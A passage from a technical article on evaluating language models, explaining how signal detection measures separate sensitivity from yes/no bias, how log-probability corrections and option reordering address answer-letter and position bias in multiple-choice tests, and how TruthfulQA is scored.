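If a model never misses or never raises a false alarm, z is infinite. The usual remedy, which *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* applies to every rate, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A perfect score then has a finite d′ that grows with the size of the test, from 4.67 with 50 true and 50 false statements to 6.81 with 1,500 of each.

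A hit rate near 100% also makes d′ and c hard to tell apart. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models can distinguish imagined items from perceived ones. The hit rates were at their ceiling, which fixed z(H) at about 2.75, so c was always about d′/2 − 2.75 and both scores depended only on the false-alarm rate. A model that seldom called a perceived item "imagined" got a high d′, even if it was only biased against that answer.

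Pooling different kinds of question causes another error. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 on both law and medicine, but a c of −1 on law and +1 on medicine. If the test has equal numbers of questions on each, the pooled hit rate is 74% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 26%. The pooled d′ is then only 1.28, which understates the model's knowledge, and the pooled c is zero, which hides its bias towards yes on law and towards no on medicine. A model's threshold can vary by subject, as GPT-4o's does: it is biased towards no on liability caps but not on other legal questions.

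The criterion, c, can also change even when the model responds to true statements in the same way. InstructBLIP's hit rate was almost the same on POPE's random and adversarial splits, but its false-alarm rate was much higher on the adversarial split. Its d′ fell from about 2.5 to 1.6, and its c fell from about −0.3 to −0.7. Because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves for true and false statements, it can fall when false statements become harder to reject, even if the model has not lowered its standard of evidence.

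### What CAST changed

*CAST*, a 2026 method for reducing object hallucination, illustrates why these distinctions matter. Vision-language models pay more attention to an image when asked to describe it than when asked other questions. CAST measures the effect of this difference on the model's internal activity and adds it back when the model answers other questions. Its developers report that it "substantially mitigates" the yes-bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and support this with counts from two splits of POPE:

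| Split | Version | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Original | 1,360 | 140 | 274 | 1,226 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular | With CAST | 1,277 | 223 | 120 | 1,380 | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random | Original | 1,340 | 160 | 197 | 1,303 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random | With CAST | 1,290 | 210 | 83 | 1,417 | 2.68 | +0.26 |

On the popular split, the original model's hit rate is 90.7% (1,360 of 1,500) and its false-alarm rate is 18.3% (274 of 1,500). The corresponding z values, 1.32 and −0.91, give a d′ of 2.23 and a c of −0.21.

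False alarms on this split fell by more than half, but misses rose from 140 to 223. CAST replaced a lean towards yes with a lean of about the same size towards no. On the random split, the original model had almost no lean, but with CAST it leaned clearly towards no.

The equations give an estimate of how much of the fall in false alarms came from the new threshold. On the popular split, changing c alone would have produced about 147 false alarms and 264 misses, while changing d′ alone would have produced about 232 false alarms and 114 misses. The new threshold therefore accounts for 73% to 83% of the fall, depending on which change one counts first.

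The model also seems to have improved. Its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%, whereas the change of threshold alone would have left it at about 86.3%. Some of the added misses may be correct answers, because some of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong.

The main results in *CAST* conflict with these counts. On the same popular split, the unmodified model has an accuracy of 81.88% and an F1 of 80.06%, which imply a hit rate of about 73%, a false-alarm rate of 9%, a d′ of 1.95 and a c of +0.37. By this baseline, the model already leaned towards no. CAST reduced that lean and cut misses by nearly half, while false alarms hardly changed. The main results come from direct sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probability, and the discrepancy may arise because the counts come from another decoding method. Until someone resolves it, the evidence that CAST corrects a yes-bias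 is weak, although d′ rises from either baseline.

### Testing whether the theory fits language models

Separating sensitivity (d′) from bias (c) is useful only if a change that should affect just the bias does not change d′. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and varied the order of the two answers in the prompt.

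Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so c could not shift. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. Reversing the answer order had similar effects, changing c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16.

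Laubrock calculated d′ from the probabilities of the two answers, as √2 × z(AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. Adding the same amount to every text's score can't change the AUC, so the shifts in d′ show that a new prompt also reorders the texts somewhat. The theory held approximately, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two models means little if their prompts differed.

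If the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. Before assistant training, the models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. Afterwards, five of the six multiplied them by at least 39.

Laubrock also found failures that changing the threshold could not fix. One test used true and false negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before training on example conversations, OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0. OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80, so it had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, which its near-constant answer hid. Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, so it tended to score "True" higher for false statements than for true ones. After the training, their d′ values rose to 3.36 and 4.54.

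Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is a less suitable way to move the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether it works like the rewards that psychologists use to make people more or less cautious. The study covered three open models, seven temperatures and 168,000 answers to factual questions. It used the average log-probability of the words in an answer as evidence for separating the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. It didn't ask yes/no questions.

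Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but also raised the AUC by between 0.071 and 0.146. The higher AUC didn't mean the models knew more, since for the Llama 3 base model on one question set, it rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes which answers a model writes as well as how probable they are, so the AUCs at 0.1 and 2.0 are based on different answers. On a yes/no test, a higher temperature would probably reduce sensitivity, because choosing more randomly moves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards 50%.

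Written instructions didn't work well either. When Cacioli told the models to be cautious, the criterion hardly moved, the two instruction-tuned models refused 8% to 11% of the questions, and sensitivity fell.

### When the two curves have different widths

Cacioli's results also conflict with the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. A tester can check whether the widths are equal by measuring H and FA at many thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(FA). Equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, which means the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. In studies of human memory, the slope is typically about 0.80.

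With a slope below 1, moving the threshold changes d′ even if the model's knowledge stays the same. This could account for CAST's apparent gain on the popular split, where z(FA) fell by 0.50 and z(H) by 0.28. A threshold change alone would produce that result if the slope were 0.56, which is within Cacioli's range. On the random split, the slope would have to be 0.35, lower than any Cacioli found, so a real gain is more likely there. The slope for LLaVA on POPE is unknown, and it may differ from the slopes for other models judging their own answers. Measuring it would require the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for every question, with and without CAST.

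Dong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's threshold for saying "yes" can move while its ability to tell "yes" cases from "no" cases barely changes. Their test, FLIPACT, asks whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They pushed the internal activity of four models towards "yes", then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. On six other benchmarks, the threshold moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could measure it. Balanced accuracy rose, by up to six points, wherever a model had started out too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where a model had started out too willing to act.

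A criterion measured on one test does not reliably predict the criterion on another. Across models, the criterion on FLIPACT barely correlated with the criterion on three of four other benchmarks. A criterion also includes any preference for an answer word. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from caution about acting by asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Four of the 16 models they tested this way seemed cautious mainly because they preferred to write "no". The other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

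### Correcting answers with log-probabilities

An evaluator can also try to remove the bias instead of reporting it beside the score. The methods start from the margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". They subtract a constant k from every margin and record a yes if the result is positive. This moves the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of the questions, so it can't add knowledge that isn't already in the model's probabilities. The methods differ in how they choose k. Similar methods correct for bias toward particular option letters in multiple-choice tests.

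Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They kept the instructions and solved examples in the prompt but replaced the question with a content-free input such as "N/A". Any preference between the answers must then come from the prompt or the model, so k is the margin for that input. Suppose the only answers are yes and no, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% after "N/A" and 60% after a real question. The margin for the real question is 0.41 and k is 0.85, so the corrected margin is −0.44. The answer changes to no because the question made "yes" less likely than it was after "N/A".

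Bhatt and Ivanova's "Generic" correction subtracts the preference a model has when given no question. It calculates this preference, k, from the margin after only the special token that marks the start of a text, with no instructions or examples, so it can't remove a bias that comes from the prompt or the subject.

Their "Specific" correction estimates k from the test questions. It splits them into five parts and, for each part, subtracts the average margin over the other four from each margin in that part. The published description gives the equivalent adjustment with its signs reversed, presumably by mistake, since that would double the average lean.

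The table shows the average results for the 16 models. A remaining bias of 0% means the correction removed the bias completely, and a negative figure means it reversed the bias. Changes in accuracy are relative to the starting value, so a rise of 5% would take a model from 60% to 63%.

| Question set | Prompt | Generic: bias remaining | Generic: change in accuracy | Specific: bias remaining | Specific: change in accuracy |
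|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Question only | −51% | −13.1% | −2% | +1.4% |
| General knowledge | With solved examples | 44% | +2.1% | 7% | +7.2% |
| Context | Question only | −36% | −6.1% | 9% | +2.1% |
| Context | With solved examples | −108% | −0.9% | −6% | +5.3% |

The Specific correction nearly eliminated the average bias every time. It also raised average accuracy, though it made the MPT models less accurate on general knowledge when the prompt contained only the question. In one case, the Generic correction reversed the bias and made it slightly larger.

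### The half-true assumption and closed models

The Specific correction sets the average margin to zero. This makes sense if half the statements are true, as they were in both question sets. If more than half are true, the correction treats the surplus of true statements as a yes-bias.

Suppose 80% of the statements are true and a model has a d′ of 2 and a c of zero. It has no bias to correct, and its accuracy is 84%. Its average evidence is still positive because most of the statements are true, so the correction would raise c to 0.6 and lower accuracy to 71%. Accuracy on this test would be highest if the model said yes more readily, with a c of about −0.69.

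A tester who knows the answers can avoid this by averaging the margins for true and false statements separately and placing the threshold halfway between the two averages. That may not take many labelled questions. Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose how strongly to push a model's internal activity towards or away from "yes". Adding a constant, chosen with the same examples, to the score of one answer word worked as well in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

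Even a well-chosen correction changes what the score measures. Corrected accuracy estimates how well a model could do with a threshold suited to the test. Users get the model's uncorrected answers, including any bias, so testers interested in its actual behaviour also need the original score.

All these corrections require probabilities for both answers, which the companies behind closed models may not provide. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the yes answers, but this is expensive and imprecise. Twenty repetitions, for example, are too few to distinguish a 99% chance of "yes" from one even closer to 100%.

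Asking for a confidence rating takes less work. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them called more than 16% of the AI-written messages "AI" with any prompt. But the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it could partly tell the messages apart even though it rarely labelled the AI-written ones "AI". The ratings from GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, which is worse than chance, so moving its threshold would not have helped.

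## The order and lettering of multiple-choice options

Multiple-choice tests don't ask for a yes or a no, so a preference for either word can't affect the score. But models can prefer certain answer letters, and many pick a different option when the order changes.

A model has a letter preference if it picks a letter, such as A, more often than that letter is correct. It is order-sensitive if reordering the options changes which one it picks. A letter preference causes some order sensitivity, because a model that sticks to the letter A picks a different option whenever a new one moves into that position. But an order-sensitive model can still spread its answers evenly over the letters, so counting its As, Bs, Cs and Ds would not reveal the order sensitivity.

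*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The question was which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. The model correctly answered A. When the options were rotated so that each appeared once under each letter, the model answered A every time, so its other three answers were electrical, solar and light. A test that used only the original order would have counted the model as knowing the answer.

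### Early findings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the answer key to find the highest and lowest accuracy each model could get by reordering the options. The gap for GPT-4 was 13 points on logic puzzles and 53 points on abstract algebra. InstructGPT's gaps ran from 43 to 74 points. A random reshuffle changes a score much less, because some questions change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong.

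They suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between two or three options and a preference for some position decides the answer. Many of the questions whose answers changed had near-synonyms among the options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of these questions. This result is weak support, since a model with a yes-bias might have said yes for any question.

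Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer to the same letter. They used MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects. These are some of the accuracies, with the standard deviation of the last four added:

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D | Standard deviation, A to D |
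|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 4.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B with the options in their original order, but 3 points lower when the correct answer was always A.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a statistic called RStd to measure letter preference. A tester groups the questions by the letter of their correct answer and calculates the share the model gets right in each group. RStd is the standard deviation of these shares. A model with no letter preference should do about equally well on each group if the correct answers are in random positions. Counting how often a model picks each letter is simpler, but the counts will also be uneven if some letters are correct more often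 than others.

### Separating the letter from its position

In a normal test, option A always comes first, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, the model's RStd on MMLU hardly changed (from 5.5 to 5.1). When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause of the bias was a preference for certain letters rather than certain positions.

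Removing the letters also changed how the model gave its answer, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the letters. The result varied between the 20 models tested. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a marked bias without letters. In two of the Llama 2 models, RStd on MMLU rose slightly, which suggests that a letter preference and a position preference had been partly cancelling each other out.

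Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, changed the order and the letters separately for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to resist both effects. They measured consistency as the average share of arrangements in which the model picks its most frequent option. On all three of their multiple-choice benchmarks, answers were slightly less consistent when only the order changed than when only the letters did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, consistency was 91.9% when the order changed and 95.6% when the letters did. These results don't establish whether order or lettering has the stronger effect in models generally, so a tester has to vary both.

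### Flip rate times positional skew

Testers have mostly summarised letter preferences in a single number, such as RStd or the spread of letter choices. Ok and colleagues show that such numbers combine two kinds of behaviour. Their derivation requires only that every option appear equally often at every letter. With four options, asking each question in four rotations (ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA) meets this condition.

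If the model picks the same option in all four rotations of a question, that question adds one A, one B, one C and one D to the count, because the option appears once at each letter. This is true whether the answer is right or wrong. Only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the count uneven.

Let K be the number of options and F the flip rate, the share of questions whose chosen option changes at least once over the rotations. Let g(r) be the share of answers to these changing questions that fall on letter r. The share of all answers that fall on letter r is then

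f(r) = (1 − F) / K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K, the share that an even spread would give, leaves

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Every letter's deviation from an even spread is therefore F times the deviation among the changing questions alone. The same must be true of the standard deviations:

SD(f) = F × SD(g).

SD(g) is the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. None of this requires an answer key.

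Here are two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions in four rotations:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changes | 50 | 10 |
| Letters chosen on the other questions (A / B / C / D) | 50 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 90 / 90 / 90 / 90 |
| Letters chosen on the changing questions | 80 / 40 / 40 / 40 | 40 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Letters chosen overall | 130 / 90 / 90 / 90 | 130 / 90 / 90 / 90 |
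| Flip rate | 50% | 10% |
| Positional skew | 8.7 points | 43.3 points |
| Spread of all letter choices | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |

The two models have identical letter counts, but Model X changes its answer on half the questions, with a mild lean towards A, while Model Y keeps the same answer on 90 questions and picks A on the other 10, whichever option is placed there. A question whose answer never changes is either right in every rotation or wrong in all of them, so a model's accuracy in two rotations can differ by no more than its flip rate. That limit is 50 percentage points for Model X and 10 for Model Y.

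If the tester calculates RStd over the same rotations, it splits in a similar way. It equals the flip rate times the spread across letters in the model's accuracy on the changing questions.

### What drives each factor

Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They did not test every model on every benchmark, which left 446 pairs of model and benchmark. For each question, they recorded the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its next word, without letting it reason first.

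The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question that flips produces at least one wrong answer in K rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed K times the error rate. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the correlation was still −0.88 among the four-option combinations with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect.

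Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. In the median combination, a question that flipped had an 85% chance of having a smaller gap than one that didn't. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's idea about uncertainty much more firmly than their 2023 evidence did, although it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

The positional skew correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.33). It followed the model's tendency to choose particular letters, which Ok and colleagues estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. Dividing this estimated tendency out of the model's probabilities lowered the skew, but doing the same with the estimates assigned to the wrong letters raised it by about a third.

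A single bias score can mislead because the factors have different causes. Ok and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In 16% of the comparisons where both changes were clear, the spread of letter choices and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. The trained models usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could be more lopsided.

### Dividing out a letter preference

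Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of its preference for that letter and its belief in the option placed there. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each letter holds every option once across all the rotations, so when the tester averages the logarithms, belief adds the same amount to every letter. Any difference between the letters' averages therefore comes from the model's preference.

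PriDe estimates the model's preference for each letter on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides the model's answer probabilities on the rest by that preference. Suppose the estimated preference is 40% for A and 20% for each of the other letters, and the model gives A 45%, B 35%, and C and D 10% each on a new question. Dividing and rescaling gives A 29%, B 45%, and C and D 13% each, so the recorded answer changes from A to B. With four options and a 5% share, the method needs an average of 1.15 queries per question, compared with four for asking every question in every rotation.

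If the assumption held exactly and the preference were the same for every question, PriDe would stop all flips, since only the model's belief in each option would be left. But in Ok and colleagues' tests, it hardly changed the flip rate, as about 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Among the questions that flipped, the share of answers on the model's favourite letter fell from 34.9% before the correction to 22.8% after it.

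### Multiplying over an ordering and its reverse

Another correction, which Sheng-Lun Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts each question to the model twice, the second time with the options in reverse. It then multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the option with the largest product. For example, a model might respond like this to the question about Australia's capital:

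| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% (at A) | 25% (at D) | 0.125 |
| Canberra | 40% (at B) | 50% (at C) | 0.200 |
| Melbourne | 5% (at C) | 10% (at B) | 0.005 |
| Perth | 5% (at D) | 15% (at A) | 0.008 |

The model would have answered Sydney in the original order, but the product favours Canberra.

Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out across the two orders, because each option gets a boost in one and an equal penalty in the other. A preference for the outer letters (A and D) over the inner ones (B and C) doesn't cancel, because options at the outer letters only trade places with each other. On four-option benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that about half of a typical model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained after the reversal.

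They compared the two corrections on the benchmarks with at least three options. In this table, the changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages:

| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct answer | Pairs of models that swap rank between rotations | Accuracy | Questions always answered with the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
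| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the reversal product both lowered RStd over the rotations from 0.064 to 0.036. The reversal product also made answers change less often and the ranking of models more stable, while PriDe did neither.

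Of the questions whose answers stopped flipping under the reversal product, 39% settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already picked that option most often across the different orders. Accuracy still rose overall because more questions settled on the correct option. In a truthfulness test, a lower flip rate is therefore not evidence that a model has become more truthful, since a model that always picks a popular misconception has a flip rate of zero.

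### Using more orderings

Averaging over all the rotations removes the effect of any fixed letter preference, since each option appears under each letter once. In the radiator example, averaging Phi-3-mini's probabilities over the four rotations would give the correct answer, heat, because the model gave heat a probability of at least 32% in every position, while each wrong option got a high probability in only one.

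Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the benefit for two small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, with 1,200 questions for each model. They counted how often two orderings of a question led to different options, so their flip rate is a share of pairs of orderings, not of questions. To see how much sensitivity was left after averaging, they compared the average over four rotations with the average over four rotations of the reversed list:

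| Model | Accuracy, one ordering | Accuracy, average of four | Flip rate, one ordering | Flip rate, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |

Averaging reduced the flip rate by only about half. Rotating a list keeps most options next to the same neighbors, and the models' answers evidently depended on more than each option's letter.

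Khan and colleagues also simulated storing the weights in four bits each. The smaller model's accuracy in a single ordering fell to 35.1%, and its answers clustered on particular letters much more than before. Averaging four orderings recovered 12.6 points of accuracy. A compressed model can therefore have a different letter preference from the original, even though both usually have the same name.

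A flip rate also depends on how many orderings the tester tries. Ok and colleagues ran some combinations in all 24 orderings of four options and found an average flip rate of 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations. Models ranked almost identically either way, so four rotations are enough to compare models, but they understate how many answers can change.

Averaging over every rotation of the options takes more queries as the list gets longer. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of a model built for choosing between options, describes results from Zhang and colleagues on two tasks with 20 options each. It reports that dividing out a letter preference and averaging over all 20 rotations cut the flip rate from 33% to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, but required 20 queries per question.

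Developers can instead train a model to be consistent. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues showed models each training question in five orderings, and rewarded them for correct answers and for agreeing with the most common choice across the orderings. On a small version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose from 68.9% to 81.9%. The same method without the features that compare orderings reached 77.9%, so most of the gain came from the training on correct answers. PriDe reached 69.5%, in line with Ok and colleagues' finding that it does little to reduce flips.

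### Larger models and other languages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the correct answer through A, B, C and D with newer and larger models. These are the gaps between the best and worst letter on MMLU in English, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five solved examples |
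|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model's 57-point gap appeared only when the prompt included solved examples. The correct letters in such examples may not be evenly distributed, and a small model may copy the pattern. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. That is true of the extremes in this table, but the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters.

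The gaps were often larger in other languages. These results are for step-by-step reasoning without solved examples:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 21 points in Chinese is very different from its gaps in the other four languages, so a small gap in English is weak evidence that the same model has a small gap in another language. The figures for each language other than English come from 1,425 questions, about a tenth as many as in English. The gap is the highest of four accuracies minus the lowest, which is positive even if the differences are random, so gaps of 2 or 3 points may not reflect a real preference.

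To check for random variation in commercial models, Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, and then asked them again in the original order:

| Model | Answers that differ when the order is the same | Answers that differ when the order changes | Flip rate over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
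| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Most of GPT-6 Luna's 34% flip rate could be random variation. Changing the order of the options flipped its answers only about 4 percentage points more often than asking the same question again, and it was the only model for which reordering clearly had the larger effect. A tester who reports a flip rate for a commercial model should also report how often its answers change when the question is repeated unchanged.

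Despite these low figures, the strongest models may still have a position preference, which might show on harder questions. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3, on questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every order. The bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers are wrong for a pattern to show. At 97% accuracy, no more than 12% of four-option questions can flip when the options are reordered. Tamba puts all the leading models above the range on MMLU and argues that testers should treat a missing signal there as "not measurable, not unbiased".

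### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Li, Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap in most of the models they tested in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 had less position bias in its reasoning ("thinking") mode than in its standard mode, and they describe thinking models as nearly immune to it. In Zheng, Yuan and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B was also more consistent with reasoning, although not always more accurate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its consistency rose from 40.0% to 53.9% while its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 24.5%.

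*More Thinking, More Bias*, another 2026 study, found more position bias on questions with longer reasoning in 12 of 13 combinations of model and reasoning method, tested on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA. This held even after an adjustment for accuracy, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had a low bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

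The two findings are compatible, because thinking models can have little bias on average, as Li, Li and colleagues measured it, and still have some on the questions they reason about longest. Those tend to be difficult, so uncertainty could explain both the long reasoning and the bias. But *More Thinking, More Bias* also includes an experiment that cut the reasoning off at different points and let the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share of continuations that shifted to an option in a preferred position rose from 16% for early cuts to 32% for late ones. This suggests the length of the reasoning itself contributes to the bias, at least in small models.

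Reasoning can also increase position bias when no option is correct. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this bias in four open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters as they made economic choices. With reasoning, the bias grew several-fold in three of the models, and in Qwen3-8B it changed direction and became larger.

### Evidence from truthfulness tests

Almost all of these results come from tests of knowledge, common sense or reasoning. Of the 12 benchmarks Ok and colleagues used, only TruthfulQA specifically tests truthfulness. They tested 36 models on the 219 TruthfulQA questions that have exactly four options, but pooled the results with those from the other benchmarks, so no flip rate or positional skew for a truthfulness test is available to compare with the MMLU figures.

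The nearest evidence concerns abstention. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options in a test of social bias, where one option says that the answer is unknown. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95.3% of the time in the other two positions. Using a single rotation would have misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between abstaining and answering when only the order of the options changed. If a truthfulness test offers "I don't know" as an option, its position may likewise affect whether a model chooses it on a particular question.

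## Clues in the answer options of TruthfulQA

Averaging over different orders of the options can cancel a model's preference for a letter, but the wording of an option can still reveal that it is correct. Two successive multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, have had this problem.

### Imitative falsehoods

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA to catch imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a model gives because people often write them. For example, a model may say that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis because it learned this misconception from its training text. Mistakes in multiplication are different, because they happen when a model hasn't learned enough from that text. Larger models should therefore make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but could repeat more misconceptions. In the original tests, the largest models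 were generally the least truthful.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. To check whether odd phrasing was causing the errors, they turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on the trivia, so the form of the questions doesn't explain why they did worse on the misconceptions.

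The most truthful model was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers. Lin and colleagues judged 58% of its answers true, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

### Free answers, MC1 and MC2

In TruthfulQA's main task, a model answers each question in a full sentence and a person grades the answer. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do the grading. On model families left out of its training data, GPT-judge agreed with the human grades on 80% to 96% of answers, depending on the model and prompt. It was least reliable on long or qualified answers.

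The multiple-choice task is cheaper because it needs no grader. In its original form, the model never sees a list of options. The tester gives it the question followed by one answer, records the probability of each word in that answer, and repeats this for every other answer. The score of an answer *a*, made up of the words w₁ to wₙ, is

log P(a) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(wₙ),

where each probability depends on the question and on the words before it. Two measures use these scores, as *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025) describe:

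- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer has a higher score than every false answer.
- MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total probability of all the listed answers, averaged over the questions.

Here is an example with invented answers and probabilities, for a question about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot:

| Answer | Label | Probability |
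|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens | True (best) | 0.004 |
| Your knuckles make a popping sound | True | 0.003 |
| You may develop arthritis | False | 0.005 |
| Your fingers become crooked | False | 0.001 |

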